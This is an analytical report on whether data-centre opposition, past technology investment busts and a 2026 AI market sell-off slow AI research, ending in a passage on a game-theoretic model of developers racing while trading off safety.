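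Moving also takes time. The company has to find land and power and apply for permits again, and construction then typically takes 12 to 18 months. A nearly finished campus can't move, so its owner has to pay for a way around the obstacle. Oracle is considering trucking gas to Jupiter, as it already does at a site near Salt Lake City, at about four times the price of pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). Trucking the gas wouldn't help with the air permit.

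Some companies fight the restrictions instead. Hill County, Texas, imposed a one-year ban on new data centres in rural areas, then dropped it when a builder sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. The Trump administration also wants to allow data centres on federal land, partly to get around state and local opposition, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* in American Journal News, a partisan outlet.

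### What opponents want

Most local objections are about electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution rather than what AI might become. In Texas, ranchers worried about shrinking water supplies. The committee that monitors Project Jupiter for the county chose water as the subject of its first two public meetings, according to KRWG's *Project Jupiter water information meetings expected in January* (2026). *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) describes simpler requests for information. In Oregon, journalists wanted to know how much water Google's data centres used, and in Memphis, neighbours wanted to know how many generators were powering Elon Musk's.

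Companies could afford to offer local communities much more than they have. Oracle (2026) has promised $50 million for local water infrastructure, about 0.03% of Jupiter's planned cost. A hundred times that amount would still be only about 3% of the cost. Oracle has also chosen a cooling system that reuses its water, redesigned the power plant to cut emissions by about 35%, and offered to offset local electricity costs.

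These concessions haven't ended the dispute over Jupiter. Some came late, and residents had reason to distrust them because new modelling requested by the state showed pollutant concentrations twice as high as the builders had reported. Tax revenue doesn't guarantee support either. Data centres pay for about 39% of Loudoun County's budget, but the county still negotiated an end to Amazon's project.

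The polls suggest that many people oppose new data centres anywhere, not only near their homes. In an ABC News survey cited by American Journal News, 72% of Americans opposed data centres in their own community, and 66% opposed building more anywhere in the country. If most opponents just wanted them built somewhere else, the second figure would be much lower. The reported results do not show how many opponents would change their minds if data centres lowered their bills.

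Politicians seem easier to satisfy. Of 34 winning candidates for governor that Data Center Watch examined after the November 2026 elections, 32 favoured stronger regulation or restrictions, but only 12 favoured a ban or moratorium, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, wants companies to disclose their water and energy use, win the community's support and pay their own energy costs. A well-funded company could meet all these conditions and build as much as before. Campaigners who oppose data centres because they fear AI would then lose many allies.

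### Moratoriums and the midterm elections

By March 2026, lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced bills to stop new data centres temporarily, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). None had passed, though Maine's came within one vote of passing in its House of Representatives. By October, Heatmap was reporting statewide moratoriums in Texas and New York. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promoted the state as a centre of AI development, but he paused about 1,800 projects until the state had studied their effects on water, the grid and local communities.

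Some construction continued despite the Texas pause. In October, work began on a 450-megawatt building for Microsoft at an existing campus in Abilene, one of the month's largest construction starts.

In the November elections, Democrats won control of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. Many had campaigned against data centres, although only about a quarter of voters called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress. Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, tracked 47 local referendums in 12 states, and voters approved restrictions on data centres in 44 of the 45 with complete results.

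Governors or governors-elect in nine states have imposed or promised a pause, and Cleanview calculates that these states have 41% of the country's planned data centre capacity. In New Mexico, governor-elect Deb Haaland intends to pause large data centres on her first day in office, probably before the state decides on Jupiter's air permit. Most of the pledges apply to projects that have not started construction, so they would not affect most of the 58 gigawatts already being built, which is nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts in operation.

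Morgan Stanley expects new state rules to divide the country into areas that are open to data centres and areas that are not. If that happens, companies could move their projects to the open states, though they would have to compete there for land and power.

A national moratorium would close that route, but it is much less likely. More than 200 organisations called for one in December 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders joined them, as did some leading House Democrats after the midterms. But President Trump supports data centres and could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. The Democrats' early bills are narrower and would ban data centres on public land. Some Senate Republicans back a Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require state regulators to hold hearings on whether data centres should pay their own electricity costs, but not to adopt such a rule.

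## What earlier investment busts did to research

Campaigns, taxes and refused permits have so far cut only a small part of the investment in AI. Investors and governments have made much larger cuts to other technologies, and twice to AI itself, when they lost confidence. These busts show what happens to research when money runs short, provided it is clear whether the cuts caused progress to stall or were a response to it.

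### The cuts of the 1970s

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it both fall sharply. Popular accounts date the first to 1974–1980. In the decade before that, AI research had depended on very few funders. The largest, the US military's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), reportedly outspent all the others combined and gave most of its AI money to MIT and Stanford, according to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. The research needed large, expensive computers and had produced nothing with clear commercial potential, so a laboratory that lost its funder could not easily find another.

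The first of these busts was in machine translation. In 1966 a panel sponsored by the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA published a damning report on the field's progress, and American funding for it largely ended.

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a pessimistic survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. The council had commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on how the brain works, but opposed funding attempts to unite the two in a science of machine intelligence. Popular accounts blame Lighthill for the collapse of British support for AI, and sometimes for cuts abroad too.

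The American cuts had another cause, which was concern during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over universities. In response, Congress barred ARPA, also in 1973, from funding research without a direct military use. But AI researchers had also given funders reasons for doubt. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. Researchers later found that many of the field's central problems belonged to a mathematical class for which nobody knows a fast general method.

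The field as a whole kept growing through these cuts. The main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership is an imperfect measure, because joining costs little and doesn't show that a member produced results. The leading laboratories probably did suffer, and their researchers wrote most of the memoirs. Still, the number of people interested in AI research probably wouldn't have nearly tripled in five years if the cuts had crippled it.

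### Expert systems and the second winter

The 1980s boom centred on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to turn customers' orders into working configurations, and said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups sold software for building expert systems, and two companies that grew out of MIT sold Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the programming language Lisp.

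Governments joined in, largely because they feared Japan would overtake them in computing. DARPA (formerly ARPA) began a large programme called Strategic Computing in 1983. The most ambitious project was Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge in a form a computer could use. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that an industrial consortium supported Cyc with more than $500 million and 400 researchers.

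Customers then found that they had to hire specialists to maintain the programs meant to replace experts. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, especially since the boom had raised AI specialists' wages. Manufacturers had sold perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988, but buyers were turning to general-purpose workstations that could run the same programs for less. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up its main effort to build a self-driving military vehicle, and later moved its computing money to high-performance machines for numerical work.

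In this bust, the disappointing results mostly came before the loss of funding. A comparison with relational databases, which store information in linked tables, supports that reading. They also began as bold ideas in research laboratories, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold them too. But customers could use them without a staff of specialists, and companies that sold them, such as Oracle, thrived.

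Several lines of AI research survived the winter:

- **Speech recognition** had progressed well under DARPA's programme.
- **Self-driving vehicles** lost DARPA's main project, but work that it had funded at Carnegie Mellon University became an important foundation for later ones.
- **Cyc** moved to a private company in 1994 and has since grown to 30 million rules.
- **Neural networks**, the basis of today's AI models, continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

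The winter was also less severe in some places. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Neural networks matter most for judging how far the winter delayed AI. The leading textbooks had ignored or dismissed them even during the boom, so neural network research had little funding to lose in the bust. Researchers could also train the small networks of the time on ordinary university computers. Meanwhile, sales of personal computers and video games paid for improvements in the chips that deep learning relied on when it took off in the 2010s. More money for expert systems in 1990 would probably not have brought deep learning forward by much, so the winter delayed AI by less than the two decades it lasted.

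### Research after the dot-com crash

The crash of 2000 is better evidence on whether losing funding slows research, because it hit companies that depended on selling new shares much harder than their competitors. The Nasdaq index, which covers the exchange where most young technology companies list, rose from 1,574 at the start of 1998 to a brief peak above 5,000 in 2000, then fell to about 1,100 by August 2002.

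*Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (Brown and Petersen, 2007) compared newer and older American companies in six industries, including computers, electronic components and drugs. The newer companies had gone public since 1970, typically with about 80 employees.

| | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares issued by newer companies, $ billion at 2000 prices | 8.5 | 45.3 | 7.9 |
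| Research spending of the median newer company, % of assets | 15.4 | 18.2 | 12.8 |
| Research spending of the median older company, % of assets | 8.9 | 7.3 | 6.8 |

Research spending at the newer companies rose and fell with their share issues. Brown and Petersen estimate that each dollar of new shares a newer company sold added about 15 cents to its research spending that year. The older companies, which paid for research out of their sales, had no boom in research spending and only a slight decline. If the technology had lost its promise, both groups should have cut back.

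The 30% fall from 2000 to 2002 may exaggerate how much work stopped, because the figures compare research with a company's assets, which had grown with the money investors supplied in the boom. Nonetheless, *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) also found that cash flow and share issues affected research at young companies but not at mature ones. The effect was large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the rise in American research spending in the 1990s.

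Nationally, the bust mainly ended the growth of research. US industry's research spending rose by 8.9% a year after inflation from 1994 to 2000, then fell by 2.5% a year until 2002. The fall was small partly because the newer companies in the six industries did only about a quarter of the research by listed US companies.

Young companies also used cash reserves to keep their research spending steadier. *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing* estimates that this reduced the swings in their spending by about 75% between 1998 and 2002.

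OpenAI cut the target of its autumn 2026 funding round by $10–15 billion. If its research spending fell by 15 cents for each dollar cut, as these results suggest, it would drop by roughly $1.5–2.3 billion. The actual reduction is probably smaller for now, because OpenAI still has large reserves, while a company with 80 employees might have had a year or two of cash.

A longer shortage could cause a longer delay. If a developer's research compute fell by 30%, as research spending relative to assets did at the median newer company, and then resumed growing fourfold a year, the model by Whitfill and colleagues implies a lasting delay of about three months. If research compute stayed level instead, the delay would keep growing.

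### What became of the fibre-optic cable

Telecoms companies spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of optical fibre, but Deseret News reported in 2001 that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use. Many people had believed that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Andrew Odlyzko, of the University of Minnesota, lists this belief among the most destructive myths of the boom.

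Technical progress made the glut worse. A single fiber strand could carry 625,000 telephone conversations at once in 1996, and by 2002 a strand in a laboratory could carry 150 million, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). The cost of sending data was falling by as much as 80% a year, and in 2001 the price of a contract to carry data between New York and London fell sixfold. Two of the largest network builders, Global Crossing and 360networks, went bankrupt.

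Equipment suppliers lost the most business. Spending on telecoms equipment grew by 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell by 24% in 2001, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). But Odlyzko points out that total revenue from telecoms services was still rising, and that mobile services were booming. People kept using and paying for the networks after investors in the companies that built them had lost their money.

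Some of the unused fibre later became useful. Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* (2006) describes companies that had bought it cheaply and were increasingly using it, while others discussed laying new cable across the Pacific. It is unclear how much of the fibre was ever used. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion on a network operators' forum, one contributor had the impression that much of the fibre from around 2000 stayed unused because better fibre came on the market.

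AI chips go out of date much sooner than cable, so a data centre that sat idle for five years would have little of value left except its building and power connection. But most AI chips are already in use, unlike the fibre of 2001, so anyone who bought them cheaply from a bankrupt owner could use them at once. The telecoms bust therefore suggests that a crash could stop new construction and still leave researchers with cheap computing for several years.

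### Start-ups in booms and downturns

Start-ups that have not gone public depend on venture investors. Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, matched 2.68 million US patents issued from 1976 to 2017 with records of venture funding. In recessions, the number of early-stage deals fell by about 30%, while late-stage deals hardly changed.

The inventions changed too. In normal times, early-stage start-ups' patents were about 2 percentage points more likely to be among the 1% most cited by later inventors than were patents from companies without venture funding. In recessions, that gap fell to 1 point, and the start-ups' patents drew on fewer fields and cited less academic research.

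Howell and colleagues then checked whether companies had become less inventive or investors had chosen less inventive companies. Companies that applied for patents in both good and bad times showed no decline, which points to the investors' choices. A lack of good ideas also probably doesn't explain the decline, because start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession kept up the quality of their patents. A revised version of the paper, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, traces the decline to start-up hubs, where investors turned to less innovative companies that were closer to making a profit.

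Booms have the opposite effect. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first funding between 1985 and 2004. They divided them by whether investors were funding many start-ups at the time or few:

| | First funded in a busy period | First funded in a quiet period |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Listed their shares | 10% | 13% |
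| Average value at listing, before new money | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding, if the company later listed | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent within three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Start-ups funded in busy periods failed more often, but their successes were larger. Multiplying the chance of a listing by the average value gives about $38 million for each start-up funded in a busy period and $26 million for each one from a quiet period. Investors apparently took more risks in booms, rather than simply backing worse companies.

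Promising new technologies might have attracted the money. To separate the effect of the money from that of the technologies, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds, which take over established companies, had raised one to two years earlier. Pension funds and endowments often set a single budget for all private investments, so when buyout funds raise more, venture funds tend to as well, whatever inventors are doing. This extra money also led to riskier and more inventive start-ups.

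In a related theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain why the most novel projects suffer most when money is scarce. These projects need several rounds of funding before anyone knows whether they work, so an investor who doubts that others will fund the next round avoids them even if the idea is good.

In AI, a downturn would therefore probably hurt new companies with unusual approaches before it hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. It could reduce the variety of research more than it slowed work on the leading models. Whether that is desirable depends on which approaches investors drop, which might include safer designs as well as more dangerous ones.

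### When a bust slows a technology

A fall in share prices, a wave of bankruptcies or a loss of public interest did not reliably slow research. The conditions that did slow it were more specific, and AI in 2026 meets only some of them.

| Condition | Research or investment suffered | Work continued | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on new outside money | Newer technology companies after 2000 | Older companies that paid for research from sales | High for neoclouds, and for OpenAI once its reserves run low; lower for hyperscalers and Anthropic |
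| Few satisfied customers | Expert systems | Relational databases; telecoms services | Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, but many start-ups have few customers |
| Few funders | Machine translation after 1966 | AI in South Korea, which had its own funding | Many funders overall, but three companies supplied most of OpenAI's money in early 2026 |
| Expensive experiments | AI laboratories that needed ARPA's money for computers | Neural networks in the 1990s | Very expensive for frontier models |
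| No other buyers for the equipment | Makers of telecoms equipment | Computer chips during the second AI winter | AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips |

Customers are the biggest difference between AI now and AI in the earlier winters. In 1973 a few officials could withdraw most of a laboratory's income. To do the same today, they would also have to stop businesses from paying for a product those businesses use every day. But sales protect AI research only while customers think the models are worth the price. Expert systems also had paying customers, and lost them within a few years because the programs cost more to maintain than they were worth.

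The last two conditions make AI more vulnerable than it was in the 1980s. Researchers who lost their grants back then could rename their projects and continue on cheaper computers. A team that loses access to a frontier developer's chips today can still work on small models and better algorithms, but it can't train a frontier model. And if AI developers stopped ordering chips for several years, no other group of customers would be large enough to pay for the same pace of chip improvement.

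## The AI sell-off of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October 2026. Over the next two months, investors sold AI companies' shares and bonds so heavily that CoreWeave could no longer issue ordinary bonds at a cost it would accept. The sell-off is the best test so far of whether a loss of investors' confidence affects AI research, and by early December there was little sign that it had.

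### From October to December

Data-centre debt was among the first assets to fall. In October, CoreWeave's bonds dropped below 80 cents on the dollar, a price typical of borrowers in distress, and their yield rose to nearly 15%, according to Mint. Bonds for projects backed by stronger companies fell less. Those for Hyperion, which Meta backs, slipped to just under 92 cents, and those for Microsoft's Project Excalibur to below 88. OpenAI had recently postponed its listing to 2027, giving safety as a reason, and Anthropic's sales growth had slowed.

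The hyperscalers reported their results in late October. Alphabet acknowledged that searches in its AI Mode earn less from advertising, and its market value fell by nearly $500 billion in a day (Love and Soper, 2026, *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*). By 30 October the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its record.

The steepest fall came on 5 November, two days after midterm elections in which many voters backed limits on data centres. The S&P 500 lost 4.4%, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that during the day's trading Nvidia was down 9%, CoreWeave 12% and the chipmaker AMD 15%, but Amazon and Alphabet only 2–2.5%. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record high.

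Yields on some CoreWeave bonds had passed 16% by 10 November, according to Wheatley's *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (2026). The company's shares jumped nearly 20% the next day on strong results but had lost the whole gain by 4 December. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* reports that the Nasdaq fell another 2.4% that day after news about OpenAI's sales. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects its current pace of sales over a year, had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months and was nearly 20% below target.

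Borrowing at a yield of 16% is too expensive to be a practical source of money, even if lenders are willing. CoreWeave would pay $160 million a year on each $1 billion it borrowed at that rate, and few data centres earn that much. Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, puts the company's return on its capital at 2–3% before tax, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter*. CoreWeave instead plans to take on new debt tied to particular customer contracts, so lenders can worry less about CoreWeave and more about whether the customer will pay.

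Other lenders, such as the banks behind Project Jupiter, still had money trapped in earlier deals.

### What investors paid for and what they refused

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked investors for money during the sell-off, with very different results. By 30 October, OpenAI had cut its target from $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI was still trying to fill the round in December.

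Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market listing in history. The company also raised about $26 billion in a private placement. It had planned to charge $70–78 a share in the listing, but demand was high enough to charge $83.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| New money, autumn 2026 | $20 billion sought; $11 billion received by 6 November | About $107 billion raised |
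| Valuation offered to investors | $1.25 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Annualised revenue | $50 billion | $68 billion (third-quarter sales times four) |
| Valuation divided by revenue | 25 | 22 |
| Operating loss in the third quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

OpenAI was therefore asking investors to pay slightly more for each dollar of sales than Anthropic was, although it was losing over twenty times as much money. Investors also found OpenAI's accounts hard to judge, whereas Anthropic had published a full prospectus. According to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI told investors in September that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had said a month earlier. One adviser to wealthy people found that no client wanted to invest in OpenAI.

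OpenAI answered the criticism by pointing to its growth. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports that the company's annualised revenue rose 70% in the third quarter and its number of business customers doubled. Stephan's (2026) *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf* reports that investors had valued the company at $852 billion in March. The reduced valuation of $1.25 trillion was still 47% higher, so many investors may have objected more to the price than to the company.

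Some buyers of Anthropic's shares had reasons other than the company's finances. Index funds had to buy them, suppliers wanted its orders, and an analyst quoted by The Korea Times thought some investors didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. The shares opened at $111.50 but soon fell to about $99.

OpenAI and Anthropic draw on similar investors, and OpenAI had wanted to close its round before Anthropic listed. One investor in both companies called OpenAI the "biggest loser" from Anthropic's listing. Some of the money that OpenAI failed to raise probably went to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI had raised nothing, the two companies together would have taken in about $107 billion during the sell-off. So far, investors' doubts have affected how funding is divided among frontier developers more than the total amount.

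Dina reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates, including MGX, were likely to be the largest backers of OpenAI's round. The deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. A state that wants data centres on its territory may accept a lower return than a pension fund would.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Circular financing is when suppliers invest in their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, and the developer spends all the money on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back as sales, so the shares cost it only $4 billion, while an outside investor would have paid $10 billion. The chipmaker can therefore afford to invest at a valuation that other investors refuse.

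This kind of money became more important as other investors grew cautious. Suppliers provided about a quarter of the $107 billion that Anthropic raised. CoreWeave is counting on hardware partners to fund part of its 2027 spending. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom support Meta's plan to sell $95 billion of securities, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

Circular financing makes small shocks milder but could make a large one worse. If the developer in the example failed, the chipmaker would lose both its stake in the developer and the developer's future orders. It would then have less money to invest in other customers, who would in turn buy fewer chips. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has warned that a "significant portion" of financing and commercial relationships in AI are "self-referencing".

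The system also depends heavily on two buyers, OpenAI and Anthropic. They account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed contracts for AI computing added up in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which counts optional extras at their maximum value. Oracle's share of these contracts, roughly $300 billion, comes entirely from OpenAI. When the news about OpenAI's revenue came out on 4 December, Oracle's shares fell 9% while Meta's hardly moved, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock*.

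### Spending plans after the fall

The hyperscalers' plans barely changed. Fitzgerald compares their forecasts of capital expenditure for 2026 at three dates:

| Forecast for 2026, $ billion | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

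Only Microsoft lowered its forecast, which it blamed on other companies delivering capacity late. Amazon and Google expect to spend considerably more in 2027. However, all four published these figures before the fall on 5 November. Their next updates, due in January or February if they keep to the same timetable, will be a better test.

The companies have protected this spending by cutting payments to shareholders. In the first nine months of 2026 the four invested $496.7 billion, almost all of the $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier they had invested less than two-thirds of their operating cash. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares in those nine months, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025.

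Microsoft also announced 4,800 job cuts and then offered voluntary departure to as many as 60,000 employees, while Google's workforce grew by 7.7% in a year, according to the Israeli news site Ynet (2026). Neither company's figures show whether it now employs more or fewer AI researchers.

Microsoft's shares may have held up because it spent less than expected. It spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, compared with the roughly $50.7 billion analysts had forecast, and its shares closed almost unchanged the day after it reported results. Shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell sharply after their reports. But Microsoft's cloud sales had also grown 48%, so lower spending may not be the reason.

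### Contracts, chips and prices

The clearest changes since October are in Microsoft's contracts with other cloud companies:

- **Oracle:** Microsoft let a rental deal from 2023 lapse and has been switching off the capacity. The hardware used an older generation of Nvidia chips, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity*.
- **IREN:** This neocloud delayed some deliveries from the end of the year to January or possibly late February, because Microsoft asked for a different network design.
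- **Nscale:** Microsoft cancelled a deal worth about $3 billion in Loughton, England, because the site might not have had power until the 2030s.
- **New projects:** It dropped a letter of intent for 1.35 gigawatts in West Virginia and decided against an expansion in Texas worth tens of billions of dollars. Securities Times' *逐步终止！美国科技巨头，大动作* (2026) reports both decisions, along with the one in Loughton.

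Some of these decisions predate the November fall, and the reasons given are mostly old chips, high costs and delays in getting power. The West Virginia project is also small compared with the 58 gigawatts already under construction in the United States. Microsoft has become more selective about the computing capacity it rents, but its total commitments to neoclouds rose from $60 billion to $80 billion in a year, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей*.

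CoreWeave, which suffered most in the debt market, has not cut its plans either. In November it raised the lower end of its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure from $35 billion to $37 billion, because it expected to install equipment sooner than planned. It also reported $132.5 billion of revenue still to come from existing customer contracts.

Judging by prices, computing seems to have been scarce still when the sell-off began. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. Oracle says that customers renewing contracts for four-year-old hardware paid 20% more than they had originally. If investors' caution had already left chips idle, rents for old ones should have been falling. These figures mostly describe the summer, though, and prices in early 2027 will be better evidence. Higher prices also slow developers directly. After CoreWeave's two increases,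 a customer with a fixed budget can rent 27% less computing.

Nvidia's sales show no damage yet. According to Xinhua, the company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier. But that quarter ended on 25 October, less than three weeks after the Nasdaq's record. Nvidia would have received many of the orders long before then, so its revenue would be one of the last figures to show a loss of confidence.

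Another reason for caution about Nvidia's figures is that the company delayed its full quarterly report on 4 December after finding serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Nvidia says the weaknesses have caused no errors in the statements it has already published, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly SEC Filing, Flags Material Control Weaknesses*.

No leading developer seems to have announced that it postponed a training run for lack of money. Anthropic delayed one, but for security reasons. Developers rarely publish their training schedules or chip orders, so smaller cuts could have gone unnoticed.

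### When research might feel it

Existing contracts will keep most of the planned computing coming for some time. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable. Anthropic can leave the largest of these, with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, but not because Anthropic is short of money. Anthropic can partly cancel another $218 billion of contracts. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September.

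OpenAI may have more freedom to cut back. It has arranged for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, roughly fifteen times its annualised revenue, but most of the cancellation terms are secret and critics question how binding some of the commitments are. If OpenAI reduced its orders, Oracle would have to find other tenants. With computing as scarce as it was in the summer, it could probably find them, and one might be a rival developer.

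Construction adds to the delay because data centres usually take 12 to 18 months to build. One that lost its financing in November 2026 would have opened between late 2027 and mid-2028. Until then, developers will mostly use computing that investors paid for before the sell-off.

Forecasts for those years conflict. Analysts at UBS think that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk. If a developer's computing would have grown 2.2-fold that year, losing 30% of the addition would make a year's progress take about three and a half months longer, according to the model by Whitfill and colleagues. However, some of the capacity at risk may still open on time or move to another state or country.

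Bank of America expects the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. SpaceX, which owns an AI business and the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, more than three times as much as in 2026.

If Bank of America is right, the hyperscalers will spend about $163 billion more than they take in, and will have to cover the gap from reserves or outside investors. They have already stopped most of their buybacks, so they have less left to cut before they have to cut spending on data centres. Investors had little influence over these companies in 2025, but may therefore be able to significantly affect how fast they build in 2027.

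### Why investors sold

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), written in May before the sell-off, divides the price of an AI share into the present value of expected profits and a bubble, which lasts only while buyers expect to resell at a higher price. Prices can therefore fall because investors expect less profit, value future profit less, or stop expecting to resell for more. All three probably happened in the autumn, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

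**Doubts about returns** are the best-supported explanation for the sell-off. OpenAI's lower revenue figures, Anthropic's slower growth and Alphabet's weaker advertising each came shortly before a fall in share prices. The consultancy Gartner estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to earn a healthy return, but that spending on AI services may bring them no more than $3.6 trillion.

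**Interest rates** rose in the United States late in the summer, and by 4 December the government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years. Higher rates especially reduce the value of companies whose profits lie far in the future. If investors require a return of 9% a year instead of 8%, a profit expected next year loses about 1% of its present value, but a profit expected in ten years loses about 9%. Neoclouds also face higher interest costs because they have to keep borrowing.

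**Project delays** worried lenders in particular. Jupiter is the best-known case, and late power also led Microsoft to withdraw from Loughton.

**Expected regulation** helps to explain the fall on 5 November, which deepened a sell-off that had started for other reasons. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, links the fall directly to the votes against data centres two days earlier. The Nasdaq had already lost 7.8% by 30 October, and CoreWeave's bonds were in distress before the election.

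**Developers' calls to slow down** seem to have had a smaller and less uniform effect on share prices. On 14 September, amid talk of an AI slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). Some investors apparently thought companies that buy chips would be better off buying fewer. If so, shareholders in those companies might welcome a coordinated slowdown that Nvidia's shareholders would oppose.

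Nvidia's shares stood 42% lower on 4 December than on 6 October, but that fall is a poor measure of confidence in AI as a whole because the share price also reflects a scandal. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over an undisclosed relationship with a businesswoman reportedly linked to Chinese intelligence. The shares rose 31.5% in a day when Nvidia reinstated him, according to AskTraders' *Nvidia Delays Report Over Control Weaknesses*, but had lost most of that gain by 4 December.

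Campaigners can claim limited credit for the sell-off. Opponents of data centres have the strongest claim, because they helped to delay Jupiter's power supply and to make data centres matter in the midterms, and investors quoted by Reuters worried about the kind of permits these opponents contest. None of the investors in that report mentioned divestment or a boycott. Critics who had long called AI a bubble shared investors' doubts about returns, but investors sold when the companies' own figures disappointed them.

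## Who slows down, who catches up, and whether safety suffers

During the sell-off, investors moved money between developers more than they changed the total. Such a shift could make AI more dangerous even if it slowed the field, because careful companies might lose more funding than careless ones, or companies might cut safety research to save money.

### A race for a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models why AI developers go faster than is good for them as a group. Three equal developers pass through a critical period that starts when AI can automate the engineering behind AI research and ends when AI outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get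 the rest. A developer that reaches the end of this period earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize but has had less time to learn how to make its models safe. If any developer causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything.

Each developer tries to maximise:

(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for waiting) × (*B* + *p* × *Π*)

Here *B* is what a developer is worth without the prize, *Π* is the prize and *p* is the developer's chance of winning it. Gan sets the prize at three times *B*, so the winner ends up worth four times as much as each loser. A developer that could arrive one month earlier would weigh the following:

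1. Getting its money a month sooner is worth 0.25%, because Gan assumes a discount rate of 3% a year.
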